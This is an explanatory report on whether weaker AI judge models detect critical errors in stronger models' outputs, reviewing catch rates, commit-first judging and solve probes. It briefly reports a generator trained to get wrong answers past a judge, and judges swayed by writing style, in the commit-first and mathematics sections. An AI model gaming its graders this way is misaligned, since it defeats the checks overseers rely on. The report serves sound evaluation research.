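# Can weaker judge models detect critical errors in the outputs of stronger models?

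## Why a model may be graded by a weaker one, and what counts as a critical error

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers, researchers and government institutes need to grade that text. A short script can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but a proof, an essay or a laboratory protocol needs a reader, and models write far faster than people read. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, point out that experts needed considerable effort to annotate a few thousand outputs, while a system in use can write that many within seconds. Other language models therefore now do much of the grading.

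This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. The model that grades is the judge, and the model whose output it grades is the generator. Papers also call the judge an autograder, a verifier or a grader. The judge is often the weaker model, and how much that matters depends on the purpose of the grade. A weak judge may be good enough for ranking chatbots by helpfulness. Deciding whether a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) can write a working plan for something dangerous is harder, because one wrong step may make the plan fail and a weak judge may overlook that step.

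### What a judge does

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, writes the whole procedure as one line:

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the task, r is the response to be graded, q is the instruction to grade it, and ⊕ joins these texts into a single prompt. J is the judge's verdict. The prompt can also include a reference answer (a correct solution, usually written by an expert), a rubric (a written list of what an output must contain or avoid, with points or levels), or arguments from a critic (another model that argues for or against the output before the judge decides).

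The judge can use only this prompt and what it learned in training. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not answer the question. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When its prompt included the passages, the same judge flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

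*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the common judging formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses, which does little to show whether either one works. Reference-guided scoring gives the judge a correct answer for comparison. The simplest format for detecting serious errors is to accept or reject the response. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this format, with judges that write out their reasoning and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". A judge that gives scores can also accept or reject responses once someone has chosen a pass mark.

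### How the judge comes to be the weaker model

In this report, a judge is weaker than a generator on a task if it has a lower solve rate, which is the share of attempts in which a model answers the task correctly by itself. Zhou and colleagues measured solve rates by having each model attempt every problem 64 times. The definition doesn't depend on size or price, and the same judge can be weaker than a generator at proofs but stronger at translation.

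Sometimes no stronger judge exists. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies this case, in which newly released models are "possibly better than the judge". The new model could grade itself, but judges tend to favour their own writing, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends a judge from a different model family for comparisons between vendors. If the model being graded is the best available, that advice leaves only weaker judges.

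Cost is a more ordinary reason. The dearest judge that Kumar and colleagues tested cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. In one experiment in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 calls to judges cost more than twice as much as the file conversions that they were grading. Training can require even more grades than testing. The developers of *QED-Nano* (2026), a small model for proving theorems, compared several graders for use in training and took the small model GPT-OSS-20B, which performed on a par with the alternatives and was much cheaper and faster. (Their yardstick in that comparison was the grades of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the result says little about agreement with mathematicians.)

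A cheaper judge can save money with almost no loss of accuracy when it has little to work out. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-OSS-20B to save on computing costs, and the two gave the same grade on 99.25% of 2,000 sampled answers. The judge only had to extract a final answer and compare it with a known one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) turns this into a general design in which an expensive model reads an examination once to extract the questions and marking standards, and cheap models do all the repeated grading. Lin's cheap judges matched the expensive ones as long as they had the official answer. The same result may not hold for an open-ended plan with no reference answer.

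A judge may also become weaker than the models it grades because they improve while it stays the same. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 2,500 expert-written questions with known answers, still lists a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge, although it now ranks models released in 2026 and the top score has reached 54.8%. Keeping an old judge makes sense because some judges are more lenient than others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several cognitive abilities at once, explains that if a leaderboard with a single judge replaces it, nobody can tell whether a model scored higher because it was better or because the new judge was more lenient.

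Replacing a judge with a newer version can change the results substantially. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning proposals. Between versions, 37%, 39% and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. The newer versions were not consistently stricter, and one gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Keeping the old judge avoids this only while the provider still offers it. During data collection for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider reclassified one judge as "legacy" after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones, and every later request to that judge was refused.

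### Critical errors and conjunctive tasks

A critical error is an error, however small, that by itself makes the whole output fail. A Sunday rail itinerary with six connections fails if one of the trains does not run that day, while a misspelt station name does no harm. A conjunctive task succeeds only if every necessary step is right, so any uncorrected error in a necessary step is critical. According to a passage on planning at fs.blog, the completion of an undertaking typically has a "conjunctive character", and people tend to overestimate the chance that such a chain of events will succeed.

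Examiners of human skills have long failed candidates for a single critical error. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a test for family-planning providers in Nigeria that used a 62-item checklist. To pass a station, a trainee needed 80% of the non-critical steps and all of the critical ones. The surgical course in *Development and Evaluation of a Proficiency-based and Simulation-based Surgical Skills Training* failed students at once for a critical error, such as not returning a sharp instrument to the table. That course defined "critical" by safety, whereas an error in a plan is critical if it stops the plan from working.

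Such a rule is necessary because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. Suppose a procedure has 20 necessary steps and a generator gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average step score is 95%, but the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A grade that averages over steps hides most of this gap. About 38 of every 100 such procedures have exactly one wrong step, and each of these scores 95% even though it does not work. With a pass mark of 90%, procedures with up to two wrong steps pass, so about 92 of every 100 pass, but only 36 of those work.

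Real errors often cluster, which violates the independence assumption. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of procedures, the other 95% would work, but if every procedure had exactly one error, none would. The average step score is 95% in both cases, so that score alone is consistent with any success rate from 0% to 95%.

Grading schemes that average scores or give partial credit are common and often sensible. *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025) includes a prompt that scores a mathematical solution by the share of its steps that come before the first error. A solution that first goes wrong in the last of 20 steps therefore scores 9.5 out of 10. This score is a fair measure of how far the solver got, but it doesn't show whether the result can be used.

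Rubrics have a related problem, since a judge using one can only deduct marks for things that someone thought to list. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took model answers to medical questions, planted one clinically relevant error in each, and had the same judge score both versions against the same rubric. A tie was the most common outcome on all three medical benchmarks they tried. In their opening example, an answer with a hundredfold dose error gets a score indistinguishable from the safe answer's. Dosage errors were among the types the rubrics detected least well, even though clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that these errors mattered.

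The errors in that experiment are seeded, meaning that someone put them into an output on purpose, so their locations are known. A natural error is one that a generator made on its own. The difference matters when interpreting results, because seeded errors may be easier or harder to notice than a strong generator's natural errors.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge grades 100 of the 20-step procedures above, of which 36 are sound and 64 contain at least one critical error. The judge's verdicts are invented for illustration.

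| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Flawed outputs | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the judge rejects, here 32 out of 64, or 50%. The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that the judge accepts, also 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge rejects, here 9 out of 36, or 25%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate (50%) and the share of sound outputs accepted (75%), or 62.5%.

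A judge that accepts every output has a balanced accuracy of 50%, as does one that tosses a coin. Plain accuracy has no such fixed baseline. If only 10 outputs in 100 were flawed, a judge that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. But balanced accuracy can also mislead an assessor who cares about critical errors. A judge that catches 30% of flawed outputs and accepts 95% of sound ones has the same 62.5% as the judge in the table, but misses far more flawed outputs.

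Misses can also inflate an estimate of capability. In the table, the judge accepts 59 procedures when only 36 work, because its 32 misses outnumber its 9 false alarms, and more than half of the procedures it accepts would fail. Statistical methods can correct the estimate if the error rates are known well enough. The averaging grade with its 90% pass mark does worse, because it catches only about 8 of the 64 flawed procedures, or roughly 12%, even if every step mark is right.

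Grading each step and rejecting the whole procedure if any step is judged faulty avoids that problem but creates another. A judge that wrongly faults 1% of sound steps will reject about 18% of sound 20-step procedures, and one that wrongly faults 5% will reject about 64%. A judge for long procedures therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms per step and must also be good at detecting a single wrong step.

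The original papers define "positive" differently. For Zhou and colleagues, a positive is an output that the judge accepts as correct, so an accepted flawed proof is a false positive and the catch rate is called the "true negative rate". For Kumar and colleagues, a positive is a defect that the judge flags, so the same accepted proof is a false negative, the catch rate is called "recall", and a false positive is sound text that the judge flags. From here on, this report uses catch rate, miss rate and false alarm rate for every source.

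### Two opposed expectations

A weaker judge could plausibly be good enough, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which Zhou and colleagues call "verification asymmetry". In their simplest example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying them together. If grading a plan is similar, a judge with a low solve rate could still catch nearly every error, because it would only have to recognise where the plan goes wrong, not come up with the plan itself.

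The opposite expectation is that a judge cannot detect mistakes it would make itself. A judge can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, regardless of how they were found. Without such a test or a reference answer, it has to rely on its own knowledge of the subject. Where that knowledge is wrong, it will approve a wrong step and may reject a right one.

Dorner and colleagues prove a result that shows how badly grading by a weaker model can fail. For example, a judge might grade answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Model A agrees with the judge on the 80 questions that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B agrees with the judge on 80 and 5, so it scores only 85, even though it is the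 better model. The judge also accepts every error in both models' answers, a catch rate of zero, although its own answers are right 80% of the time.

This is an extreme case, because the judge makes every error that the stronger models make and does not use their reasoning. A judge that reads a whole procedure has more information. It may detect that a quantity changes between two steps, or that a step uses something no earlier step prepared, even if it could not write the procedure itself. It is less likely to detect a step that is internally consistent but factually wrong, unless it is more accurate than the generator on that point.

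## Choosing a judge: is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Factoring is one of many problems where checking is easier than solving. Computer scientists group such problems in a class called NP. If the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is evidence for it, called a certificate, that a fixed procedure can check quickly. A completed Sudoku is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution, and checking it means reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A formal proof works the same way, since a program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, even if the proof took years to find. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links this idea to the distinction psychologists draw between recognising a fact and recalling it.

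In all the mathematical cases, the check covers every way the answer could be wrong and needs only the problem and the answer. A plan in ordinary prose has no such check. A reader of the Sunday rail itinerary can confirm that each train leaves after the previous one arrives, but needs a timetable or prior knowledge to tell whether the 14:10 runs on Sundays.

A judge who accepts a plan is also claiming more than one who rejects it. Once someone has pointed out a cancelled train, almost anyone can confirm that the itinerary fails, but a judge has to check all six connections to show that it works.

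Checking an answer can even be harder than producing it if the certificate is missing. Anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that the many studies that found verification easier than generation all checked solutions against a given standard. It also cites a contrary result from software testing, where models were better at writing checks for a program's output than at telling which checks were correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems does not improve its ability to check its own answers, even on the same task.

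### Do better solvers make better judges?

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, directly compared models' ability to check answers with their ability to produce them. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Taking one right and one wrong answer to each question gave them 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

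The judge had to pick the right answer from each pair. It saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got no credit for a pair if its two choices disagreed. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing, but a judge that guessed independently each time would be right both times for only 25% of pairs.

They then had four of the models solve the same questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved and then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

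| Model | All pairs: solved / judged | Mathematics: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 / 57 | 59 / 75 | 74 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 / 64 | 61 / 66 | 88 / 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58 / 57 | 63 / 70 | 67 / 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 / 47 | 38 / 64 | 64 / 26 |

Overall, the two percentages are close for every model. But in mathematics all four models did better as judges than as solvers, and the reverse was true in coding. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote correct programs for 64% of the coding questions but did no better than chance at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

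The overall match may come partly from the prompt, which tied judging to solving by telling the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two. Later models that reason at length before answering did much better, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. The weakness in coding was therefore a limit of the older models, not of judging code in general.

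Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but it judged only 44.8% of its own correctly. GPT-4o had solved fewer questions than Claude but was better at judging Claude's pairs, scoring 53.9%. The selection of questions put Claude at a disadvantage, because every pair came from a question it sometimes got wrong. But an assessor who has a model grade its own work faces the same problem, since the errors that matter are on the questions the model gets wrong.

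In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They measured the solve rates of 37 open models on nine sets of problems and used 21 of the models as judges. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves or from other models in the same family. When the answers came from other families, the miss rate fell slightly as the judge's solve rate rose. Larger judges rejected fewer right answers, but their miss rates did not fall consistently with size and often rose.

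A judge can therefore become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors, so an assessor should compare judges' catch rates, preferably on outputs from the generator being checked.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to filter answers with a judge. Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented table of 100 procedures above, 27 of the 59 accepted procedures work, or 46%, compared with 36% of all procedures, so the gain is 10 points. In the study's problem sets, the gains were largest in mathematics and logic and smaller for factual recall. That fits the argument about certificates, because a judge can redo a calculation from the page but must already know a fact to check it. A plan that depends on facts about the world is closer to the recall problems.

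*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports less encouraging results. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. They accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. They also failed to detect small, local errors in nearly correct answers, and critical errors in long plans are often of this kind. Giving the judge explicit criteria improved its accuracy.

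A strong generator's writing can also mislead a weaker judge. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong. Judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) picked the right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge, Qwen 2 72B, was right 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the problem set. Judges tended to prefer the more capable model's answer even when it was wrong. When the researchers swapped the final results or masked the numbers, the judges often kept their original choice, which suggests that they were responding partly to writing style.

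Across these studies, a model's ability to solve problems is a useful but loose guide to its ability to judge answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the link varies with the difficulty of the problem.

### Small judges that have the answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small judge models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, grade two generator models' answers to eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Each judge saw the reference answers and gave 64,824 verdicts in each format. A program determined which verdicts were right.

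When given the reference answer, the best judge, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), was right 89.55% of the time, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) came close at 88.22%. Judges with fewer than about 2 billion parameters were less dependable, and the weakest judge was right only 43% of the time when it had to answer in one word. Laddha and colleagues did not compare these models with a large proprietary judge, although the paper's subtitle is about whether small models can judge as well as large ones.

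Roughly 60–65% of the top three judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. For Phi-4, these errors made up about 6.5% of all verdicts. The share of wrong answers a judge accepts depends on how many of the graded answers were wrong. If one in five were wrong, a judge with Phi-4's figures would accept about a third of them, despite being nearly 90% accurate overall and having a reference answer in its prompt.

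Some of these errors may come from the marking program. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text, six of the judges scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they were allowed to reason. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless they shared most of their mistakes or the program had mismarked some of the answers.

### Making the judge answer first

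A judge that has no reference answer can write its own. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which is separate from the 2025 study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, tested a strict version of this idea that others now call commit-first judging. The judge first writes its own final answer, then accepts the generator's answer only if the two match.

Whether the judge solves the problem before or after seeing the generator's answer makes a large difference. Zhou tested a small judge on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The generator that wrote these answers had been rewarded in training for getting answers past such a judge. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution with the generator's answer already in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

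Zhou also proves a limit on the miss rate. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It cannot do so more often than it is wrong, so

miss rate ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's solve rate on the problems that the generator gets wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%.

A good overall solve rate gives little protection if the judge and the generator fail on the same problems, so s is measured only on problems that the generator gets wrong. In the example from Dorner and colleagues, the judge solved none of the questions that the stronger models got wrong, so s is zero and the limit allows a miss rate of 100%.

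Commit-first judging also causes false alarms. If a question has only one correct answer, the judge accepts a correct output only when it has solved the problem itself. A judge that solves 40% of the problems the generator gets right will reject the other 60% of the generator's correct answers. In Zhou's programming experiments, commit-first judging made results worse for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

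### A cheap judge that did better than an expensive one

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examines what happens when the judge's own answer may be wrong. The experiment used four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 generated the answers and Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge, with the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 as an alternative.

In each run, the generator wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, 96 in all. Half of each program's score came from a set of visible tests and half from the judge, and the two highest-scoring programs in a round became the starting point for the next. A second set of tests, hidden from both the generator and the judge, measured whether the programs worked. Gozel counted a program as a grading failure if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

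Gozel also ran a solve probe, in which each judge attempted each task three times, and scored the answers with the hidden tests. The twelve calls cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The ranges 1–2 and 2–3 touch, so they become 1–3, but 1–2 and 3–4 should stay separate. Many of the generator's programs merged 1–2 and 3–4 too, and the visible tests had no case that would expose the error. With Opus as an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. Opus described what the faulty line did and gave that as a reason for full marks.

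The probe results may explain this. Opus solved this task in one of three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of the same misunderstanding. Haiku solved it in all three attempts. When Haiku judged the programs, only 4 of 96 scored well but failed.

Gozel then had Opus commit to an answer first, and the number of such programs fell to 0 of 96 in both runs. Opus's recorded answer for this task was correct, but if its true solve rate is near one in three, a single answer would usually be wrong, so the result may be partly luck.

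Another task was to convert written durations into numbers, and neither judge solved it in any of its three attempts. In two runs with ordinary judging by Opus, 37 and 41 of 96 programs scored well but failed, although both runs had reached fully correct programs by the last round. When Opus committed to its own answer first, the counts rose to 50 and 75. That answer wrongly accepted badly formed durations and passed two-thirds of the hidden checks. One of these runs ended with programs that also passed exactly two-thirds, yet their average score was 0.99. The other run mostly recovered.

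On the other two tasks, the generator wrote correct programs from the start, so the judges had no errors to catch. The evidence comes from two tasks and one family of judges, and Gozel ran Haiku only once on each task and setting. Opus and Haiku also made only three attempts each at the range task. If they were equally good at it and succeeded four times in total, one of them would still get three of the four successes 40% of the time. The much larger gap in the judging runs makes a real difference between them more likely. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders, but has published the run records and the hidden tests.

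Even so, one clear case is enough to show that price and general ability don't determine which judge is weaker. On the range task, the cheaper model had the higher solve rate in the probe and was much harder to mislead. *SLMJury* also reports that a single judge's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. When giving one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 97.5% of the time on school mathematics and 55% on HellaSwag. An assessor therefore has to measure each judge on the kind of task it will grade.

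Ready-made software is unlikely to include commit-first judging. Gozel checked 24 default judge set-ups from eight widely used frameworks and found none that used it. In nine of them, the judge was told to work through the problem while it could see the generator's answer, the arrangement that failed in Zhou's test.

### How to run a solve probe

The assessor starts with tasks similar to those the judge will grade and prepares checks that no candidate judge will see. These can be hidden tests for code, correct results for calculations, or an expert's list of what a written plan must get right to work.

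A whole plan has no single final answer to match, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. The method might be adapted by breaking the plan into narrower questions that have definite answers, but this has not been tested. For the rail itinerary, a judge could list the trains that run between two stations on a Sunday afternoon before it sees which one the plan uses.

Each judge should then attempt every task or question more than three times, because a judge that fails one time in five still has about a 51% chance of passing all three attempts. Its chance of passing ten out of ten is only about 11%. The generator should attempt the same items, to show whether the judge is weaker and which items both fail.

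The results point to different choices:

- If a judge solves nearly every item, it is a good candidate, and it can commit first wherever answers can be matched. It still needs a test on outputs with known errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the *JudgeBench* coding questions but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.
- If it solves an item only some of the time, one committed answer is too risky. The assessor can collect several and send the item to a person when they disagree. The failed attempts are worth reading, since a judge that keeps making one mistake will probably accept that mistake from a generator, as Opus did on the range task.
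- If it never solves an item, it should not commit first on that item. It needs a reference answer, or the assessor needs another judge. It may still catch some errors by reading, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's results in mathematics suggest, but the probe cannot show how many.
- If the cheaper judge solves more of the items, the assessor should prefer it for that kind of task. Between judges with similar results, the findings of Lu and colleagues favour one from a different family than the generator.
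- If the judge and the generator fail on the same items, the judge's approval means little there, however well it does elsewhere. Those items need a reference answer or an expert.

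## How many errors weaker judges miss in mathematical and scientific reasoning

The share of errors a judge catches depends on which model wrote the solutions as well as on the judge. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having each of 15 models judge solutions from all 15, including its own, without a reference answer. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o.

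The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, and 1,196 multiple-choice questions on 14 college subjects. The other 901 tested reasoning in ordinary language and included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A solution counted as right if its final answer was right, so the results don't cover solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

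### A stronger generator's errors are harder to catch

In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions generated by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those generated by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems that all of them got wrong at least once, so harder problems can't explain the difference. The judges usually accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and nearly all of them when the generator was strong. Catch rates also fell as generators got stronger in the other two areas they tested, and for nearly every judge.

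Qwen2.5-72B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-32B, but it is the weaker model in the sense used here. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 20–30% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B solved about 60%.

A fall of this size can make a judge almost useless as a filter. Suppose a judge grades the 100 invented procedures from earlier, of which 36 work, and accepts 95% of the working ones. If it catches 68% of the faulty ones, about 63% of the procedures it accepts would work. If it catches only 17%, that share would drop to 39%, barely above the 36% from accepting everything.

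In one of the mathematics problems, for example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd or both are 2, so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the probability of an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out the correct answer of 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o wrote that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even, omitting the case where both people pick 2. The rest of its solution was consistent with that mistake and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement and accepted the solution, although it had found the correct answer when judging Llama-3.1-8B.

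Zhou and colleagues conclude that weak generators tend to make errors that are visible in the text, such as contradictions, while strong generators make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. To test this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing answers in 98,782 wrong solutions. It found fewer of these problems in stronger generators' solutions. But GPT-4.1-mini was itself acting as a judge, so it may have missed more errors in those solutions, as the other judges did.

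Plans can contain the same kind of error. If a generator wrongly assumes that the 14:10 train runs on Sundays and plans every later connection around it, the itinerary has no contradiction for a judge to notice.

Catch rates still declined when Zhou and colleagues used judges that reason at length before answering, a 235-billion-parameter judge, and two other prompts. In one of these prompts, they told the judge to solve the problem first, but it could already see the generator's solution, so this did not test commit-first judging.

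### How the difficulty of the problem matters

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the average solve rate of the 15 models. On easier problems, judges accepted more of the right solutions, but their catch rates showed no clear trend. The exceptions were the two judges that reasoned at length, which also caught more errors on easier problems.

False alarms were more common on hard problems because judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the generator's. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to match. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of its false alarms.

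On some hard multiple-choice questions, judges did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It will reject every right answer and accept half of the wrong ones, assuming these are evenly split between the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%.

The link between solving and judging, which Tan and colleagues had found in *JudgeBench*, took three different forms:

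- On hard problems, with average solve rates of 10–30%, better solvers were hardly better judges. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and did not rise at all in the other two areas.
- On medium problems, with average solve rates of 40–50%, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's solve rate, and the correlation was above 0.9.
- On easy problems, with average solve rates of 80–90%, balanced accuracy rose steadily until the judge solved about 90% of them, and then rose steeply.

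Even a perfect score on a solve probe, which tests whether a judge can solve the problems itself, doesn't show which judge is better. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points.

Using a stronger judge also made little difference on the hardest problems and with the strongest generators, which are among the cases that matter most to an assessor. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by how much each raised the share of correct solutions among those it accepted. In these cases the two performed similarly, and neither raised that share by more than about 10 percentage points. In language reasoning, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen caught more than GPT-4o.

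These results don't rule out that a judge could do better on hard problems. Even the best solvers in the study solved them no more than about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging improves only once a model can solve such problems fairly reliably, and none of the 15 models had reached that level.

### Would a stricter pass mark solve the problem?

Catch rates fall with stronger generators, possibly because judges are less able to tell a strong generator's right solutions from its wrong ones, or because they are more lenient towards everything it writes. If judges are only more lenient, a higher pass mark would solve the problem.

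Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested 19 reward models, which score answers instead of giving verdicts, on answers to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong.

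The judges in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues may have behaved similarly. Suppose that a judge's confidence in right and wrong solutions follows two bell curves of equal width, and that it accepts 90% of a weak generator's right solutions and catches 68% of its wrong ones. If its confidence were higher by the same amount for all of a stronger generator's solutions, and this lowered its catch rate to 17%, it would accept 99.7% of the right ones. It would tell right from wrong as well as before, but the confidence it requires to accept a solution would be far too low for the stronger generator.

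Acceptance rates in the experiment approached 100% for the strongest generators, so greater leniency could explain much of the fall. Leniency explains the prime-number example less well, because the judge repeated the false statement in its own reasoning without any sign of doubt.

If the judge gives scores, an assessor can use Iyengar's method to remove a strong generator's advantage. But this requires a sample of that generator's outputs that experts have confirmed to be right, and there may be none for a capability that no model has shown before. The method makes catch rates similar across generators but doesn't guarantee that they are high, and Iyengar's comparison covered only two generators from one family.

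An assessor cannot make a judge stricter by raising its pass mark if the judge outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". The assessor could ask for a score instead, or run the judge several times and count the rejections, but Iyengar did not test whether either would remove the advantage. Counting votes has limits, because some errors mislead almost every judge. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On average, these judges accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers and 93.1% of the right ones.

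Stricter instructions can have a similar effect to a higher pass mark. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a structured grading procedure reduced the number of flawed proofs a judge accepted by a factor of up to 2.5. However, the judge also rejected more sound proofs, and its overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

Judge models can be too lenient or too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on them, cites a language model that missed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and a reward model that missed only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of right answers. The reward model's miss rate was measured on errors inserted on purpose, so it may miss a larger share of errors that occur naturally.

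Judges' leniency can also vary between questions. On GPQA, Iyengar found that a question's difficulty correlated with both the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. A single pass mark for a whole test may therefore be too low for some questions and too high for others.

### Proofs by frontier models

A written plan is more like a proof than a problem with a final answer, because every step has to be right. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were frontier models at the time. They gave these models 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step as right or wrong.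 Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

The annotators labelled a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right. A solution was sound only if all its steps were right, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 were sound. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were sound.

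Each of the 29 judges had three tasks. In the step-level task, the judge labelled every step of a solution as right or wrong. The response-level task used the same labels, but a solution counted as rejected if the judge labelled any step wrong. In the error-identification task, the judge had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none.

The table shows the catch rates of six judges on each task. The last column gives the number of solutions each judge would accept, calculated from its response-level results.

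| Judge | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions caught | First error named correctly | Solutions accepted (42 were sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 93.7% | 62.7% | 46 |
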